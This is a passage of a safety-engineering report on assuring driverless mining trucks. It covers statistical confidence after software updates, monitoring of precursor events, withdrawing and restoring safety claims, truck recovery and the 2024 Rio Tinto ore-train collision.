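The mine's claim that the stop fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 would be useful under all four regimes, but it would not be enough on its own. A nuclear regulator would also want to know who had independently checked the software, and a rail regulator would want to know whether the company could keep the failure rate within that limit.

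### What insurers, controllers and workers need

An insurer's premium has to reflect both the risk the mine claims and the insurer's doubt about that claim. Suppose a collision costs $10 million. If the mine's bounds are right, the insurer can expect 0.002 collisions a year, costing $20,000. If the insurer is only 95% sure of the bound on the stop, it would in the worst case expect 0.10 collisions a year, costing about $1 million. Evidence that removes doubt could therefore save the mine more in premiums than a slightly better detector. An insurer that covers many mines with the same software also faces the risk that one fault could cause accidents at all of them.

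According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Western Australia's safety law prohibits insurance against fines for offences under it. A mine can therefore insure against the cost of a wrecked pickup, but not against a fine for ignoring a known risk.

Control-room staff need enough information to restart a stopped truck safely. The 2015 code lists remote restarting without awareness of the surroundings as a risk. If the mine has 24,000 needless stops a year and two real demands, controllers will find something in the truck's path about once in every 12,000 stops. Controllers who clear needless stops every shift will probably start to approve restarts without looking. The mine could require a clear camera view of the whole path, and send someone to inspect the road when dust blocks the view.

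Workers in Western Australia have a legal right to stop work that exposes them to a serious and immediate risk. On a haul road, they also need a way to stop the trucks. The 2015 code calls for emergency procedures that can shut down the machines and isolate all or part of the autonomous area. A hand-held stop button is a sensible addition, but it cannot replace the protective stop. If the worker takes 1.5 seconds to react, the signal takes half a second and the brakes take another second to engage, a truck at 40 km/h travels 64 m on level ground before it stops. Managers must also accept some unnecessary presses, because workers who expect a reprimand for lost production will hesitate to use the button.

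### Behaviour that people can anticipate

An autonomous truck can have a very low accident probability and still be unpleasant to work beside. If it takes a different line through the same bend each time, a pickup driver cannot tell ordinary variation from the start of a fault. The driver may brake unnecessarily, keep too far away to work properly or, after enough harmless surprises, stop paying attention.

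An autonomous machine can follow its planned route correctly and still cause an accident if the people nearby do not know the plan. In August 2014, a driverless truck at a Western Australian iron ore mine turned across the path of an oncoming water cart, and the two collided. The truck was following its assigned route, but the water cart's driver had not expected it to turn.

Road accidents provide weaker evidence. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò et al., 2017) covers 26 crashes. About 62% were rear-end collisions, and in most of these another vehicle ran into the autonomous car. Unexpected braking could plausibly explain some of them. But the sample is small, and a car that is often stationary or slow will be hit from behind more often anyway.

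Experiments suggest that designers can make it easier for people to tell what a machine will do next. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues found that people coordinated better with a robot arm when its movements revealed its goal early than when it moved only to complete its task. Results from a laboratory arm may not carry over to a 500-tonne truck, but a truck could similarly show which way it will turn by moving towards that side of the road well before a junction.

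The traffic code already has conventions that driverless trucks can follow. Mine driving rules must match those of public roads as far as practicable. Drivers sound the horn once before starting the engine, twice before moving forward and three times before reversing, each time with a five-second pause. The 2015 code also describes indicators that show whether a machine is in autonomous or manual mode. The mine could also fix a truck's route whenever a pickup is within 150 m and display that route in the pickup. This would make routing somewhat less efficient near people, but the planner could still change routes freely elsewhere.

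The mine can test the result before stage 4 by showing light-vehicle drivers 200 recorded encounters, pausing each one just before the truck turns, brakes or gives way, and asking what the truck will do next. If drivers are wrong 12 times about driverless trucks but only four times about manned ones, the driverless trucks are not ready for mixed traffic, even if the protective stop has passed every staged demand. Every wrong guess on a real road is a potential conflict, and the mine's calculation allows for only 200 conflicts a year.

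## Keeping the guarantee valid after updates and incidents

The mine's claim about its protective stop expires after twelve months, or sooner if the software, sensors or brakes change. In those twelve months the mine will probably open new roads, go through a wet season and receive several software updates. After any of these, the evidence may no longer support the claim, even if no truck has hit anything.

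### What can void the claim

Retraining the detector can void the claim about the stop, but so can updating the planner, because the planner affects which situations the stop has to deal with. Suppose the mine has halved its detector's misses in dust, so the detector misses 6.6 vehicles in 10,000 demands. A new planner then prevents half of the demands that arise on clear days and nights, but none of those in low sun or dust. Dust now accounts for 31% of demands instead of 20%, and the miss rate rises to 8.9 in 10,000, above the allowance of 8. The mine is slightly safer, with 12% fewer misses a year because there are fewer demands, but its claim about the detector is no longer true.

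New equipment can also undermine assumptions about people. In June 2024 the New Zealand ferry Aratere ran aground with 47 people aboard, after changes to a safety-critical steering system. The ship had a full crew, but they did not know enough about using the new steering console in an emergency, according to Maritime NZ's *KiwiRail sentenced over 2024 grounding of Aratere* (2026). A court fined the operator, KiwiRail, $375,000 in May 2026. A mine that changes how controllers restart a stopped truck runs a similar risk if it announces the change to them only by email.

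A new haul road brings different slopes, traffic and backgrounds, and drivers may not know it exists. The intersection where the driverless truck and the water cart collided in Western Australia existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*.

Sensors usually deteriorate more gradually. If scratches on a lens cut the detection range from 100 m to 70 m, a truck at 40 km/h on the dry 10% descent can no longer stop in time, because it needs 71 m. Nobody has changed anything, so no approval process would catch the problem.

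### Evidence needed after an update

When the supplier replaces version 4.2 of its detection software with version 4.3, the mine could discard its old test results and start again, but that seems wasteful if the new version differs only slightly. Adding the old results to the new ones, however, assumes that version 4.3 is certainly no worse.

Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to cover the cases in between. The assessor states a prior confidence θ that the old version meets its target ε, and a confidence φ that the new version fails no more often than the old one. If the old version has passed *a* demands and the new one *b*, with no failures, the assessor's confidence that the new version meets the bound *p* is at least:

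$$C=\frac{(\theta+\phi-1)(1-\epsilon)^{a+b}}{(\theta+\phi-1)(1-\epsilon)^{a+b}+(1-\theta)(1-p)^{a+b}+(1-\phi)(1-p)^{b}}$$

This formula is slightly simplified because it assumes the lowest plausible failure probability is close to zero. The last term in the denominator covers the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than the bound. Only demands on the new version reduce that term.

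Suppose the assessor was 90% confident that version 4.2 fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, and the version then passed 830 demands without a failure. That was just enough for 95% confidence that it fails on at most 1 in 1,000. If the assessor is 99% sure that version 4.3 is no worse than version 4.2, confidence in the same bound for version 4.3 starts at 93.9%. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it starts at 73%. The table shows how many demands version 4.3 must pass without a failure to bring confidence back to 95%. The last column uses the 4,093 demands that the mine actually staged.

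| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New demands after 830 on the old version | New demands after 4,093 on the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 242 | 0 |
| 95% | 912 | 615 |
| 80% | 2,190 | 2,343 |

At 20 staged approaches a day, 242 demands take about 12 working days and 2,190 take about 110. A mine that receives an update every three months could not finish the longer test before the next version arrived.

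In the bottom row, the longer record on the old version slightly increases the number of new demands. A very long perfect record makes it more plausible that the old version was nearly perfect, so "no worse" becomes a harder standard for the new version to meet. The row also looks odd beside the 830 demands that version 4.2 needed. Zhao and colleagues explain a similar result for cars by noting that the assessor had strong direct grounds for trusting the old version, but trusts the new one only by comparison. In their example, a car model has driven 69 million miles without a death. A new version needs about 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99% sure that it is no worse, and about 170 million if only 80% sure.

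The 99% figure is difficult to justify. By the (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) rule, three earlier updates that all proved no worse would support 80%, but 99% would require 98 such updates. The mine can get better evidence by running version 4.3 on working trucks while version 4.2 still controls the brakes. The fleet has about 17,000 encounters a month, and the mine can review every vehicle that the old version detected and the new one missed. Most of these encounters are ordinary, so the crew should also replay the recordings of its staged demands in dust, provided that the supplier did not use them to train the new version.

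Zhao and colleagues apply the same formula to a vehicle that moves to a new place or season. The formula is less useful in these cases because few assessors could be 99% sure that a detector tested in summer is no worse in winter. If the assessor in this example were only 10% sure, the method would give no confidence in the bound, no matter how many demands the detector passed.

Doubt also accumulates over several updates. If the assessor is 80% sure about each one, the guaranteed confidence that the software still meets its original target falls from 90% to 70% after one update and 50% after two, unless new tests restore it. Keeping the old version available is a useful precaution. If version 4.3 performs poorly, the mine can go back to version 4.2 and rely on its record of 4,093 demands, as long as the sensors, brakes and operating conditions are still the same.

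### Monitoring precursors

Collisions are too rare to be a useful sign that a mine's safety claim has failed, so the mine has to monitor the more frequent events that precede them. Mines can collect a lot of data on these events. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022) compares 998 safety-related incidents involving driverless and manually driven trucks at one site in Western Australia.

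A company with twelve mines like the invented one would expect two real demands on its protective stops each month. If demands arise independently, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of six or more is:

$$1-e^{-2}\sum_{k=0}^{5}\frac{2^k}{k!}\approx0.017$$

An alarm set at six would therefore go off by chance in about 1.7% of months, or about once every five years. But the alarm is slow to detect a real change. If the rate doubled to four a month, it would go off in only about 21% of months.

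The single mine would need a whole year to collect as many demands, so it is better to monitor the conflicts that reach the planner. There are about four a week, and an alarm set at nine or more would go off by chance in 1.7% of weeks. If conflicts doubled, it would go off in 37% of weeks, typically within three weeks of the change. The mine also has to record the number of encounters, because otherwise a busy week could look like a failure of traffic separation.

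Detection distance gives an even earlier warning of worn sensors. The pickups' transmitters show where they are, so each truck can log the distance at which its sensors first detect each one. A truck has about 14 encounters a day, so if this distance has a standard deviation of 15 m, the truck's weekly average has a standard error of about 1.5 m. A drop of 5 m should therefore be visible within a week.

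The invented mine might agree on these rules in advance:

| Signal | Trigger | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts reaching the planner | Nine in a week | Check closures and signs; keep light vehicles off the worst junction | Shift supervisor |
| Real demands on the stop | Three in three months | Keep trucks and light vehicles on separate roads until engineers find the cause | Mine manager |
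| Detection distance of one truck | Down 5 m in a week | Park the truck and inspect its sensors | Maintenance supervisor |
| Truck outside its operating conditions | Any case, such as visibility below 100 m | Stop the truck and find out why it was still running | Control room |
| Demand that the stop missed | One | Park every truck with that detection software; withdraw the claim | Safety manager |

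Three demands in three months would happen by chance in only 1.4% of quarters. Each rule produces few false alarms, but ten independent weekly signals with this false alarm rate would produce about nine a year, and people may start to treat alarms as routine.

### False reassurance from quiet data

A year without a missed demand is very weak evidence that the protective stop works. If two demands arise that year, a stop that meets its bound of 1 failure in 1,000 demands has a 99.8% chance of passing both. The chance is still 81% for a stop that fails on 1 demand in 10, and 25% for one that fails half the time.

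The record may also show few events because something has broken. A detector that can no longer detect pickups in dust will not log any stops for them. If needless stops fall below the mine's usual 460 or so a week, the detector may have improved, or it may be missing objects it used to detect. Fewer near-miss reports could mean that drivers have become safer, or that they stopped reporting after a supervisor reprimanded someone for filing one. The mine should therefore investigate unexplained decreases as well as increases.

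Zhao and colleagues also reject safety claims extrapolated from the trend in disengagements, which are occasions when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. Disengagements can become less frequent because the software improves, but also because drivers become less cautious or the company chooses easier routes.

Regular tests provide better reassurance than an absence of reported failures. If the crew stages 20 unannounced demands on one day each month, a stop that has deteriorated to 1 failure in 100 demands has a 91% chance of failing at least one test within a year, compared with 2% for a stop that fails on 1 demand in 10,000.

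### Withdrawing the claim

A single missed demand can justify parking the whole fleet. Suppose managers believed there was a 1% chance that the latest update had broken the stop so badly that it fails on half of its demands, and a 99% chance that it fails on 1 in 1,000. When the stop misses a demand, the probability that the update broke it rises from 1% to 83%. Every truck with that software would have the same fault, so parking only the truck involved would leave 39 others at work with it.

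After withdrawing the claim, the mine can no longer use it to justify running driverless trucks among pickups, but it doesn't have to stop all hauling. It could return to stage 3 of its release, with safety drivers aboard, or go back to an older software version whose evidence still holds. It should also tell the supplier, since other mines may be running the same software.

The person who withdraws the claim should not be responsible for production. The supplier usually has the best tools for investigating a miss, but it also has an interest in blaming dust or the driver, so the mine's independent reviewers need the same recordings. Driverless running in mixed traffic should resume only when engineers have found the cause and tested the correction. If they can't find a cause, the failure may have been bad luck, but the assessor then has to count it in the calculation, which greatly increases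 the number of demands needed.

### Recovering stopped trucks

When a driverless machine breaks down or loses its radio link, people have to approach it, move it and restart it, often with some of its normal protection switched off. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a near miss in this situation. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless haul trucks stopped, as they should when they lose communications. When two operators tried to board the trucks to recover them manually, both trucks unexpectedly drove forward.

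Both trucks had reached a safe state by the invented mine's definition. Standing still protects the driver of a passing pickup, but someone climbing the truck's ladder also needs to know that it cannot start. WorkSafe WA recommends that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It also recommends assessing the risks before allowing anyone to manually override safety controls, and considering whether to move the trucks by remote control instead.

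Other Australian regulators have raised related concerns. After a driverless truck hit an excavator at Goonyella, a coal mine in Queensland, the state's inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after communications outages, according to Australia's Mining Monthly, a trade publication. The chief inspector said the equipment had no defects. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Fact sheet* (2025) on collisions involving autonomous equipment lists effective isolation among the critical controls mines should review.

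Even brief recovery work can account for most of the collision risk. Suppose the invented mine recovers 100 trucks a year with the protective stop switched off, each recovery takes an hour, and 1 in 10,000 ends in a collision. Recovery takes up only 0.04% of the fleet's working time, but it adds 0.01 collisions a year, five times the mine's target of 0.002. The 4,093 staged demands don't measure this risk, because the stop was switched on in all of them.

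### The 2024 ore-train collision

On 13 May 2024, a driverless Rio Tinto ore train hit a stopped train about 80 km from Karratha in Western Australia. The most detailed account is the Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024). It says a driverless train with 240 loaded wagons broke in two at 8:05 pm the day before, after applying too much power over a crest. Workers removed the front 18 wagons and began preparing to attach recovery locomotives to the north end of the other 222.

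At about 12:10 am, a mayday call warned the crew of a possible collision. Two workers were on the stopped train and four were on the ground within metres of it. At about 12:23 am, according to the union, a second loaded driverless train ran into the south end of the wagons.

The union believes that controllers sent an "on-site override" to the wrong train. Rio Tinto had introduced this command after an earlier collision so that recovery locomotives could approach disabled trains safely. It was meant for trains with a driver, who would have 30 seconds to respond before the brakes came on automatically and had to stop short of the protected area. The train from the south had no driver to notice the mistake. A supervisor was supposed to check each override before a controller issued it.

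Rio Tinto said that nobody was nearby or hurt, according to Creamer Media's *Rio Tinto says an iron ore train derailed* (2024). This may be less of a contradiction than it seems, because the workers were at the opposite end of 222 wagons from the impact. The company rejected the union's claims, Australia's Mining Monthly reported. A week after the collision, it said it was confident that its signalling, AutoHaul driverless system and procedures were safe, but it had suspended the override during the investigation, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024).

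The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) initially gave a different sequence. In a statement quoted in Mining Magazine's *Autonomous train derailment under investigation* (2024), it said that a recovery train had reportedly hit the train it was sent to recover, and that its enquiries were focusing on the signalling systems and whether people had followed them. ONRSR does not appear to have published findings since. The collision is not among the key investigations in its 2024–25 annual report, and its list of prosecutions had no entry for the collision in July 2026. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau chose not to follow up the collision, according to Australia's Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*.

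The cause therefore remains unconfirmed. If the union is right, the reliability of the normal signalling hardly mattered, because someone had overridden it. In that case, the system should have refused the command on a train with nobody aboard, instead of relying on a supervisor to catch the error. By the union's times, about 13 minutes passed between the mayday call and the impact, while the illustrative ore train described earlier can stop from 80 km/h in about two. Neither side has publicly explained why the train was not stopped. Either the controllers had no effective way to stop it, or they did not realise which train was the danger.

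An Australian accident involving a train with a driver provides firmer evidence about improvised operating rules. In February 2020, after a fire damaged signalling equipment near Wallan in Victoria, the track operator introduced temporary rules and changed them several times as delays grew. ONRSR found that nobody had formally assessed the risks before the temporary rules took effect. A driver who did not know about the latest change entered a diversion at more than 100 km/h, and the derailment killed two rail workers. The track operator later agreed that its executives must approve a risk assessment before such rules take effect.

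The invented mine needs a separate claim for recovery, with its own conditions. For example, the mine could clear all light vehicles from the road, limit recovered trucks to walking pace and give each person near a truck a key that prevents the truck from starting. If the conditions are not met, the truck should stay where it is.

### Continuously updated safety cases

A safety case for a mine with frequent updates can go out of date faster than people can revise it. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that software can identify which claims a change affects. They cite earlier research that found maintaining safety cases was mostly manual, costly and prone to error.

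In this framework, some monitors check assumptions while the machine works, and others track a confidence score for each claim. If an assumption fails, or the score drops below a threshold such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then plan what new evidence to gather based on its cost and the claim's importance to safety.

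At the hypothetical mine, replacing the detector would reopen the claims about the protective stop and each driver's overall risk, but the claims about braking distance and traffic separation could stay in place. Operating a truck in 80 m visibility would also reopen the claim about the stop, even if nothing had gone wrong. This would improve on an annual review, which might not look at the visibility records for months.

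So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the part that applies before a machine enters service. Their software rebuilds the written argument automatically when results from the model checker PRISM change, but engineers still have to link results from their other verification tool by hand. They demonstrated the software on an illustrative inspection robot at a nuclear site. The monitoring and the handling of updates are still proposals, so there is no evidence yet of whether the framework detects invalid claims in service or how often it raises false alarms.

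The safety case templates of Lee and colleagues (2026) and the ship controller of Vázquez and colleagues (2026) address parts of the same problem, but neither shows that a regulator would accept a safety case that changes without human review.

Automatic updating seems most useful for withdrawing claims. A computer can reliably detect when the software version or the visibility no longer matches the claim, and excess caution does little harm. Restoring a claim is more dangerous, because software can produce a tidy new argument from a wrong model. The framework also lets engineers adjust a monitor's threshold after collecting new evidence, and a mine under pressure to keep hauling could use this to silence an inconvenient alarm. Abeywickrama and colleagues would keep people involved in high-stakes decisions. For the protective stop, that should mean software can suspend the claim at once,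 but only a person outside production can reinstate it. Software also cannot shorten the 110 working days a crew needs to stage the 2,190 approaches that provide new evidence.
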